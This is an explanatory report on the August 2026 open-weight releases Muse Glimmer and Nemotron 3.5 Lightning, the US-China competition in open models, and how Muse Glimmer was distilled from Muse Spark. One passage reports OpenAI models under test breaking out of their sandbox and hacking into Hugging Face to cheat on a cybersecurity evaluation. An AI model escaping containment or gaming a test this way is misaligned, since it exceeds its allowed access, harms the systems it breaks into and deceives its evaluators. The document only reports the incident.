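# Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: the August 2026 open-weight releases and the claim that America is catching up to China

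## Two open-weight releases on 10 and 11 August 2026

In August 2026, two American companies released AI models one day apart. Muse Glimmer comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning comes from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Both models are small by that year's standards, and anyone can download them. Less than four weeks earlier, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a far larger downloadable model. Some commentators, including the Indian broadcaster WION, read the two releases as an American admission of having fallen behind China in downloadable models. That reading combines a claim about the quality of the models with a claim about the companies' motives, and either could be true without the other.

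Meta released Muse Glimmer on Monday 10 August. The model has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which are usually counted to measure its size. Meta intends it for agents that run on an ordinary Mac or PC with no connection to the cloud. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. The smallest text version in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for home users, is a 16.8-gigabyte file that fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, commercially or not.

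Nvidia followed on 11 August with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Nvidia (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write). Nvidia intends the model for a narrower job than Meta intends for its own. In Nvidia's launch post, a large model plans the work and Lightning handles the high-volume parts: reviewing code, calling tools, watching security alerts and answering billing questions. The licence is OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and it too allows commercial use.

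### What a downloaded model allows

A model's trained parameters are also called weights, and an "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. "Open-source", in the strict sense, also requires enough data, code and rights to study the model and rebuild it, but companies often use the term for open weights alone. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers download such models, called Meta's release "open source" in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), although Meta's model card has only one sentence on the training data. Nvidia comes closer to the strict sense because it publishes as much of its data and methods as its licences permit, though some datasets from outside suppliers stay private.

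The alternative is a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface). The API lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The customer's data therefore goes to the developer, who also decides which requests the model will serve and how long it stays available.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference in practice. As Uren recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The leading closed models were no use because the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an intruder. So the company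 ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

That story involves two separate advantages. A closed lab could have removed the first obstacle by relaxing its safeguards for a vetted customer, and some labs run such programmes for security firms. Keeping the data in-house, however, depends on having the model on one's own machines. Permanent access does too, because nobody can disrupt access to a file already on a user's disk. In June 2026 US officials briefly disrupted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals, as Gordon reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026).

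A user with the weights can also retrain the model. Hugging Face says that, in practice, a light retraining of Muse Glimmer needs at least one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a full retraining needs at least eight. Malicious users can retrain the model too, and Uren points to research from May 2026 in which safeguards were removed from open-weight models quickly and easily.

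### Llama and Meta's retreat

Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights. It launched its Llama family in February 2023, and several later versions gave outside developers strong models to download and modify. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) says Llama brought Meta influence over the wider industry, even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta set its own conditions in the Llama licences. From Llama 2 onwards, for example, a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had these conditions in mind when he called Apache 2.0 a step up from the "janky" old licences in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026).

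Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta responded by spending heavily on a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hiring Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The unit's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Claw Times, a small site that drew on CNBC's reporting, wrote that selected partners got a private preview through an API, that paid access would follow, and that Meta said only that it hoped to open later versions. Llama's free distribution had never produced income from access fees.

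Meta's public return to open weights was abrupt. Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). It had probably made the decision earlier, since Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had already argued for American open models in the *Wall Street Journal* in July. He made the case again in a long essay on 10 August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the announcement as another restart of a struggling strategy.

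### The Chinese families and Nemotron

By then Chinese companies had built several families of open-weight models. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its new model sent American share prices down. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, publishes the Qwen models, and Meta compared Muse Glimmer with one of them. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and its successors found users in Silicon Valley. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

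Chinese labs released several models in quick succession in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek's V4, released in April, could run on processors made by the Chinese company Huawei, and by July it cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Gordon says the lead among Chinese labs changed hands repeatedly during the year, so "China's open models" refers to the work of competing labs rather than a single programme.

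According to Uren, Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that the reasons for giving models away were to contribute to research and to win acceptance abroad for Chinese models. DW adds that American restrictions on advanced chips pushed Chinese firms towards open models built on technology that was merely good enough. Price is also a factor, since outside companies can host an open model and pay only for hardware and electricity, not for the developer's research.

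Nvidia largely filled the gap that Meta left in American open models. It announced its Nemotron 3 family on 15 December 2025, releasing the smallest model, Nano, immediately and planning the larger Super and Ultra for early 2026, as Invezz reported in *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025). Nvidia also released weights, datasets and training tools. Constellation Research wrote in *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as US open model momentum picks up* that Nemotron "filled the void for US open models".

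Nemotron was the main American family of open-weight models, but there were others. OpenAI had published two models under the name gpt-oss, Google had its Gemma series, and Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model in the same week as Kimi K3. Nvidia's reasons for releasing open-weight models differ from those of a company that depends on selling access to its models. Nvidia sells chips and software, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes Nemotron as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for both. Lightning replaces Nemotron 3 Nano at the small end of the range.

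### Kimi K3 and the alarm of July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model and over ninety times as many as Muse Glimmer. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot reported scores near the top on most of its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. But it wrote that K3 still trailed the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

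Much of the shock came from the timing, because many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for another six months. The price also mattered, though less than the headlines suggested. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5, but that was still about seventeen times the price of DeepSeek's V4. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) placed K3's price nearer to those of Anthropic's mid-tier models than to those of Moonshot's earlier, cheaper models, and warned that first-day benchmarks and viral demos might overstate its reliability in real work.

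Investors reacted quickly to K3. On Friday 17 July the main share indexes of South Korea and Taiwan closed more than 6% down and Japan's market lost 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with American technology companies, closed 1.5% lower. Investors feared that if capable models became cheap and freely available, the vast spending on American data centres might never pay off. Yet some of the steepest falls were in Chinese shares, with Z.ai losing 28% and MiniMax 16%, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026). Shareholders evidently saw K3 as a threat to any company selling a competing model, in either country. K3 was not the only cause. A sell-off in chip shares had already begun, and The Next Web lists the war in Iran, weak results at Netflix and worries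 about interest rates among the other triggers.

Officials in Washington had been uneasy about Chinese open models for some time. On 15 July, the day before the launch, Albergotti's *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026) reported weeks of rumours that the White House would act. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence, and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at the same models. Colleagues who feared the measures would hurt innovation blocked both. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that K3 had revived the effort, and that the departure of some of those opponents had helped.

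President Trump's advisers disagreed about whom to blame. David Sacks, long his chief adviser on AI, faulted the American labs for weakening their models with guardrails, as Nusca reports in *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models* (2026), and accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to remove their open competitors. Within days, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, instead accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by covert, large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". At the same time, the White House defended open weights and ordinary distillation, as Axios explains in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

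How much distillation contributed to K3 is still unclear. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on his company's systems. His colleague Dean Ball did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because an American lab has reason to prefer the explanation that its work was stolen.

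Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Under the licence, a company that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Running K3 well requires Nvidia server racks that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to an estimate in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026). Most people who use K3 will therefore do so through another company's API, and seven providers were offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter the day the weights appeared. Muse Glimmer and Lightning, by contrast, can run on a machine that fits under a desk.

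The administration had not imposed the threatened measures when Meta and Nvidia released their models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that the administration had weighed sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley. The government's new framework for reviewing advanced models before release is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

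### Timeline, 16 July to 11 August 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 and promises the weights by 27 July. | Moonshot AI |
| 17 July | Share prices fall in Asia and the United States. In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping commits China to continued open-source releases. | Gordon |
| 20 July | News breaks of a renewed push inside the Trump administration against Chinese models. | Axios |
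| 23 July | British and American government institutes publish a joint evaluation of K3's cyber capabilities. | Axios |
| By 24 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Fable, and Bessent threatens sanctions. | Axios |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the K3 weights. | Willison |
| 5 August | Meta launches Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. | Patience |
| 10 August | Meta releases Muse Glimmer and promises to open Muse Spark 1.2. | Nolan |
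| 11 August | Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. | Nvidia |

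## What the companies and the press said about China

The story that America is catching up to China in open weights contains three claims: that American open models trail Chinese ones, that Meta and Nvidia have admitted it, and that the two August releases are attempts to close the gap. Writers often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence. The first can be checked by testing the models, while the second depends on what the companies themselves have said. The third is harder to establish, because both companies had several reasons to publish and no reason to say publicly which mattered most.

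Few people disputed that summer that American open models were behind. Guancha's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters report, said Chinese start-ups were in the lead and described Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max (from Alibaba, which is not a start-up) as a match for the best American systems. In October, Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that without two Western releases announced that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

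### How the press read the two releases

The analyst firm Constellation Research linked Nvidia's launch to Meta's the day before and remarked in passing that American open models were "lagging" the Chinese alternatives. It cited no test to support this and did not suggest that either company had admitted it.

The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* goes much further, calling Nvidia's ambition "catch-up, not leadership" for two main reasons. Nvidia's next large model, Nemotron 4, would have somewhat more than a trillion parameters, well short of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Nvidia also chose to compare Lightning with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B rather than an American model. The Next Web adds that Nvidia trails China "on its own account", which is the closest the coverage comes to reporting an admission by Nvidia.

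Little evidence supports that phrase. The Next Web quotes no Nvidia statement about trailing anyone, and it credits the plan for Nemotron 4 to The Information, a technology news site. According to the same account, Nvidia wants the model to compete with the best open models in the world, which is a goal rather than a claim about how its models rank. Even if Nvidia confirmed a plan for a trillion parameters, it would be conceding only that Moonshot had built a larger model, and a smaller model can beat a larger one if its developer trains it better.

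Nvidia's choice of Alibaba's Qwen for comparison is also weak evidence that it was admitting a Chinese lead. Nvidia reported that Lightning finished a set of agent tasks 30% faster than Qwen at similar accuracy. Companies usually compare their products with one that customers already know and that they can beat on some measure. Nvidia therefore treated Qwen as the standard among models of that size, but claimed that Lightning was at least its equal.

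*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think-tank Chatham House, describes Nvidia's release as a break with an American habit of keeping models closed, which it attributes partly to security and to the military importance of AI. This overstates the novelty, because American companies had already released open-weight models, including Nemotron 3, Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss.

Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, summarises an article in the trade magazine Analytics India Magazine that presents Muse Glimmer as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This motive is plausible even without Meta's confirmation, since many of those developers had once used Llama.

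Chinese state media took up the theme two weeks later, after news that Nvidia was spending $6 billion on technology and engineers from the start-up Poolside. Global Times' editorial *Nvidia wants to 'copy China's homework' and we welcome it* (2026) is triumphant but also doubts Nvidia's sincerity. It warns that an "American DeepSeek" may turn out to be an expensive shell if Nvidia uses open source only to generate chip orders. In the paper's news article *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure*, Tao (2026) quotes a more measured judgement from Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who saw a strategic adjustment under competitive pressure and no fundamental change of view in the American industry.

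Several American writers who described Meta as catching up meant with American rivals, not Chinese ones. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors that it could still compete. In Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, "catchup" describes the Muse Spark launches, which followed an effort to chase the same two companies. Meta could be behind both Moonshot and Anthropic, but evidence that it was struggling against Anthropic doesn't show what it had admitted about China.

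### Zuckerberg's essay

Meta's fullest statement is *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay Zuckerberg published alongside Muse Glimmer. Most of it is about who should control superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capability. He wants to distribute it so widely that people, companies and governments can check one another. He argues mainly against American labs that he believes would concentrate the strongest systems in a few hands. He discusses foreign competition mostly in one section, "Ensuring American Leadership".

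Zuckerberg assumes that the United States is ahead in AI as a whole. He writes that American labs may in some cases extend "our lead", that a delay of even a month could cede it, and that a margin of two months is worth a great deal. But on open source, he writes, "Foreign labs currently hold several advantages here". The one reason he gives is that American labs must comply with many additional restrictions on training data. He argues that Washington has to reduce that friction "if we want American open source models to lead over time".

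Zuckerberg seems to accept that foreign open models are ahead, or soon could be, though he does not say that American ones trail. He lists what America must change in order to lead in open source, which he probably wouldn't do if he thought it already led. He also defends people's right to use "the leading open source models -- wherever they come from". He does not rank any models, including Meta's, or name a Chinese lab. He mentions China by name only when discussing energy and construction, which he says are easier to build up there.

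Alongside this point, he asks for looser rules on training data, though he does not list the rules he objects to. He also writes that some people have tried to frame distillation as harmful, but that he would protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Zuckerberg's principle does not distinguish between open and covert copying. Taken literally, it would allow much of what Kratsios had accused Moonshot of doing, and it would also let Meta learn from its rivals' models. Ars Technica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. Meta did not need the principle for Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from its own Muse Spark.

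Zuckerberg's explanation for the foreign advantage is weaker than his description of it. American rules on training data also apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Moonshot itself ranked Kimi K3 below the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rules cannot be the whole reason American open models trailed. A more direct explanation is that the American labs with the strongest models chose not to release their weights. The rules might still be a greater burden on a developer that earns nothing from access fees and has to pay for data, but Zuckerberg does not argue this.

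Mark Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips because they have slowed foreign labs. But he opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, and would rather make American ones the best in the world. He had taken the same position before the release, in a July interview with the Financial Times, where he called a ban "not an effective solution" and criticised rivals who wanted controls (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*). Meta also has an interest in opposing such restrictions, since a government that restricted one downloadable model could later restrict Meta's.

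Two Chinese reports show how little the essay resembled a concession on AI models. Wu (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *扎克伯格呼吁美国政府重新审视AI模型蒸馏政策*, headlined the call for Washington to rethink its policy on distillation and described the rest as an argument about openness. Guancha's headline did mention an American disadvantage, the difficulty of building data centres. Neither outlet reported an American admission about AI models, though their readers would have enjoyed one.

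### The July letter and its signers

Nvidia's main public statement on the politics of open models that summer was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter dated 24 July and signed by 25 companies and organisations. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and two European developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026).

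Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter, though press reports often treat it as Huang's own. He thinks its purpose was to counter any instinct in the government to limit open weights over safety concerns. The timing supports him, since the letter appeared four days after news of the renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

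The signers begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose freely shared code now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights could do the same for AI. A hospital or a small firm could adapt a good model without training one from scratch, keep control of its data, and save the most expensive models for the problems that need them. More developers could compete, which would lower prices. The signers concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

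On this basis they ask policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation, but more carefully than Zuckerberg did. They describe ordinary distillation as a widely used technique, but say that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern that calls for targeted legal remedies. Meta signed this narrower defence seventeen days before Zuckerberg published his broader one.

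Shepard (2026) noticed that the letter's signers mentioned neither China nor Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had come out only eight days earlier. They write of extending American technological leadership, as if it already existed, and come closest to mentioning foreign rivals when they warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. They say leadership should be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI spreads into every sector of the economy. This is a convenient standard, because the United States could meet it even if the best open model came from Beijing.

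The signers may have kept silent for tactical reasons, since praise for Chinese models would have helped the officials who wanted to restrict those models. Either way, nobody can fairly quote the letter as an admission that America trails. The signers also ask Washington not to restrict open models, American or otherwise, so a government that followed their advice would leave Kimi K3 and Qwen on the market.

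The first critics of the letter looked at who had not signed. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and that these closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown. Tom's Hardware said that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. That was only loosely true, because Meta was already giving selected partners access to the closed Muse Spark.

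The division into two camps did not last. Willison counted 235 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI. A day later, the page of signers in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Google, Amazon, Intel and SpaceX. The Next Web's article on Lightning repeated the outdated claim that OpenAI and Google had not signed.

Anthropic had still not signed the letter. According to a Constellation Research headline, the company opposes a ban on open models and favours safety testing for all models. The letter's signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a company that thinks every powerful model needs a test before release could object to that phrase without objecting to open weights. OpenAI did sign, which suggests that selling closed models didn't rule out signing.

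In Huxiu's *孙占卿：美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争* (2026), the Chinese researcher Sun Zhanqing raises a more basic objection to the letter's comparison with the 1980s, which is that weights alone do not let a developer rebuild a model the way source code lets one rebuild software. The comparison therefore suits Nemotron better than Muse Glimmer.

Sun still sees the letter as a response to China. He describes an emerging American strategy in which companies keep their most capable models closed and earn their revenue from them, while releasing open-weight models to compete for developers, technical standards and foreign markets. He thinks Chinese success pushed the United States toward open releases because company interests and national strategy had begun to align.

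### Huang's commercial argument

Huang has a simpler reason for giving models away, which is that free AI increases demand for chips. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) put this reason in its headline on the day of the Lightning launch. When a capable model costs nothing to license, more companies can afford to use AI, and they use it for more tasks. Every task needs computing power, much of which comes from Nvidia's processors. The Next Web says Nvidia has never hidden this motive, and Chen Jing gave the same explanation to the Global Times.

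The argument holds only if AI use grows faster than efficiency improves and the extra work runs on Nvidia's hardware. If use grew more slowly, cheaper AI would reduce the number of chips needed. When both conditions hold, Nvidia profits from good open models whoever makes them. Nvidia promoted Muse Glimmer to its own developers as a model for its desktop and workstation hardware, quoting a speed of 20,000 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. It can also profit from Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which needs Nvidia server racks to run well.

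So Nvidia would have had reason to publish Lightning even if American open models had been the best in the world. The release is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia was admitting they were behind, though competition with China could still have been one of its reasons. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei's processors. If developers around the world settled on Chinese models and those models came to run best on Chinese chips, Nvidia would lose the extra demand that free AI is supposed to create. Popular American open models would give Nvidia some protection against that, so Huang can want both to sell chips and to beat Chinese models.

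Nvidia's later marketing also kept to customers' interests. When it launched Nemotron 4 Super in December, the slogan was "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*).

### Did anyone admit that China leads?

On 3 August, a week before Meta's release, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, conceded outright that China was leading the AI race thanks to open-weight models, and said it might catch up with the American model developers that year. Li (2026), in *美AI平台称中国领先AI竞赛*, also reports that Delangue would not be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

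Zuckerberg blames American rules, while Delangue credits a Chinese habit of collaboration and sharing, and says American developers risk falling behind because each works alone. Looser data rules would do little to make American labs share their work. Delangue has an interest of his own, because Hugging Face's business depends on developers wanting open models, and it had signed the July letter. His forecast about the frontier needs more support than his observation about open weights. In October Lambert wrote that people in the industry were asking where Moonshot and Z.ai had been since their summer releases.

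Neither Meta nor Nvidia said anything as plain as Delangue's statement. Zuckerberg warns of foreign advantages while asking for looser rules on data and distillation, and the case for looser rules is stronger if foreigners are ahead or about to be. An admission is most convincing when it hurts the speaker's interests, and this one did Meta very little harm. It may still be true, and it agrees with what outsiders such as Lambert were saying, but it is poor independent evidence of a Chinese lead and does not confirm the tests.

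Warnings about China also serve companies that want the opposite policy to Zuckerberg's. Amodei said in May that Chinese labs were six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios recalled after Kimi K3 appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI were stressing the security and intellectual-property risks of highly capable models and lobbying for closer scrutiny, according to a New York Times report cited by Huxiu. They see a narrowing gap as a reason to protect American models, while Zuckerberg sees it as a reason to release them openly. Both sides gain when officials worry about China, so neither is a neutral source on how close the race is.

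Meta and Nvidia said almost nothing about national rank in their product announcements. The selling points Willison quotes from Meta's launch post include finishing whole tasks and using tools reliably. China comes up in Nvidia's launch material through a speed comparison with Qwen. This silence is weak evidence either way, because a company would leave national rank out of a launch post whether it knew it was behind or had never thought about the question.

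### What else the releases were for

Both models are far smaller than Kimi K3, and neither company presented its own as an answer to it, which makes it harder to argue that Meta and Nvidia were trying to close the gap. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), which carries the Reuters report in English, links Muse Glimmer to demand for AI that runs on people's own devices. Hugging Face recommends it for privacy, lower costs and "just hacking around". Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop, so it is not an option for a user who wants an agent to read private documents there.

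Cost is the other common explanation. Constellation Research thinks Meta had "read the room" as the cost of running AI surged and businesses wanted control of the models they used. Nvidia made the same appeal more explicitly with NeMo Switchyard, free software released alongside Lightning that sends each step of a job to whichever model suits it. The Next Web cites a trial by the software company LangChain on 145 tasks, in which Lightning shared the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Only 7% of the calls went to Opus, which cut the bill by 74% compared with using Opus alone but lowered accuracy by about six points. Used this way, Lightning takes business from American closed labs at least as much as from Chinese ones.

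Small models can still be part of a contest with China. Qwen is strong at this size, and a developer who builds an agent on Muse Glimmer may stay with Meta when it releases a bigger model. The best evidence that Meta intends this is its promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 and Zuckerberg's remark, in a video released with the essay, that larger models would follow soon. Nolan reads the essay as presenting Meta's open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. For Nvidia, the best evidence is the reported plan for Nemotron 4. On 18 July, more than three weeks before either release, Axios wrote that some American companies were "scrambling to fight back" and counted Nvidia's expansion of the Nemotron family as part of the response.

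## Meta's account of how Muse Glimmer was built

Meta described Muse Glimmer in a launch post and a model card in August. The Muse Glimmer team's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report dated 26 October, eleven weeks after the release, gives much more detail. These documents barely mention China, but they bear on the claim that America is catching up because they show how much Meta drew on Muse Spark, its far larger closed model, to build Muse Glimmer, and include test-by-test scores against a Chinese model of about the same size.

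### A dense model that fits in 32 gigabytes

Meta started by requiring the model to run within 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, which it considers the practical ceiling for consumer hardware. It then had to decide how to use that memory. A dense model uses all, or nearly all, of its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most of the parameters stay idle and each token needs less arithmetic. But each idle parameter takes up as much memory as an active one.

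Meta compared one dense design with two MoE designs, one that activates an eighth of its experts for each token and one that activates a sixteenth. It sized all three to fit in 32 gigabytes. For each design, Meta trained a series of progressively larger models, measured how well they predicted text, and extrapolated the results to full size. Meta chose the dense design because that design used training compute 2 to 2.5 times more efficiently.

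That result depends on the memory limit and covers only the cost of training, not the speed of the finished model. An MoE is faster because the computer has to read only the active parameters for each token. Nvidia chose an MoE for Lightning at nearly the same total size.

The finished model has about 29.6 billion parameters. About 25.2 billion are in its 52 layers, 2.7 billion in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and 1.8 billion in a separate component for images.

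Long agent sessions also need memory for the KV cache, which grows with the session. For every earlier token, each layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which let later tokens refer back to it. Muse Glimmer has 32 attention heads that refer back in parallel, but they share only two sets of keys and values. Each key or value has 128 numbers of two bytes each, so a layer stores 2 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 bytes (one kibibyte) per token, and all 52 layers store 52 kibibytes. *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, by the independent researcher Raschka, gives the same figure and lists 64 kibibytes for Qwen3.6-27B and 840 for Gemma 4 31B.

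Meta saves more memory by limiting how much earlier text most layers process. Three of every four layers cover only the latest 2,048 tokens, and the fourth covers the whole session. The model's standard context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 131,072 tokens. At that length, the cache should need about 1.8 gigabytes, compared with 7 if every layer covered the whole session.

Raschka points out that Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 natively support twice that context, and considers Meta's figure a little short for agents. Unsloth, which makes software for running models locally, lists a maximum of 262,144 tokens. Meta designed the model so that others could extend its context, but trained it only up to the shorter length.

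The perception encoder processes images. It cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each square into numbers and merges the results in groups of four. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 squares and then 256 tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words. Meta kept the encoder frozen, so its parameters did not change during training. Muse Glimmer can also process video as a series of still frames, though Meta did not optimise it for that. It cannot take in sound, and it produces only text.

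### Pre-training on Muse Spark's probabilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, the target is the token that came next in the text. Muse Glimmer was instead trained by distillation, with Muse Spark as its teacher. For most of pre-training, its targets were the probabilities that Muse Spark had given to the most likely next tokens.

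The general loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose there are only three, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The terms are then:

- 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.2355
- 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.3) = −0.0811
- 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) = −0.0693

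They add up to about 0.085. The loss would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's, and training changes the student's parameters a little at a time to bring the two sets of probabilities closer. The text alone would have shown only which token came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that the second token was twice as likely as the third, so the student gets more information from the same sentence.

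Muse Spark, the teacher, has too large a vocabulary for Meta to record every token's logit at every position, so Meta logged only the 256 highest during Muse Spark's own pre-training. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 tokens. Leaving out the other logits creates a bias. If Meta had kept only the top two tokens in the example and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the student would have learned to give the third token a probability of zero instead of 10%. To correct for this, Meta used the distillation loss for the first 95% of pre-training and the actual next tokens for the last 5%.

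The student's data mix was similar to the teacher's, according to IT-Online, a South African news site whose article closely follows Meta's launch post. Meta has not published how much data it used in total. When comparing designs, it assumed 550 training tokens per parameter for a dense model, which would be about 16 trillion tokens at this size. At the end of pre-training, Meta averaged the parameters of the last saved version with those of three slightly earlier ones, and the averaged model predicted text better than the last version alone.

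Distilling a model in this way requires access to the teacher's logits, and customers of a closed model mostly receive finished text. If Moonshot did copy Anthropic's Fable, as Kratsios alleged, it probably had to use a method closer to the later stages of Meta's training, in which Muse Glimmer learned from transcripts of Muse Spark at work.

### From predicting text to using tools

Mid-training had two phases. In the first, Meta added synthetic data, including worked solutions and reasoning traces, to ordinary text. In the second, it lengthened the context from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added records of agents using tools. It also stopped using the teacher's logits in this phase because they were less reliable on long, agent-heavy material.

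Real records of personal assistants at work are hard to collect in bulk, so Meta generated fictional users and their data. A model created a person with an age, region and personality, added a job and habits, and gave the person 10 to 14 contacts. It then generated weeks of emails, calendar entries, documents and messages, and proposed tasks the user might set, with criteria for judging the results. An agent attempted the tasks, and Meta discarded attempts that failed or ended in a false report of success. When a successful attempt contained a bad tool call, Meta kept the attempt but did not train on that step.

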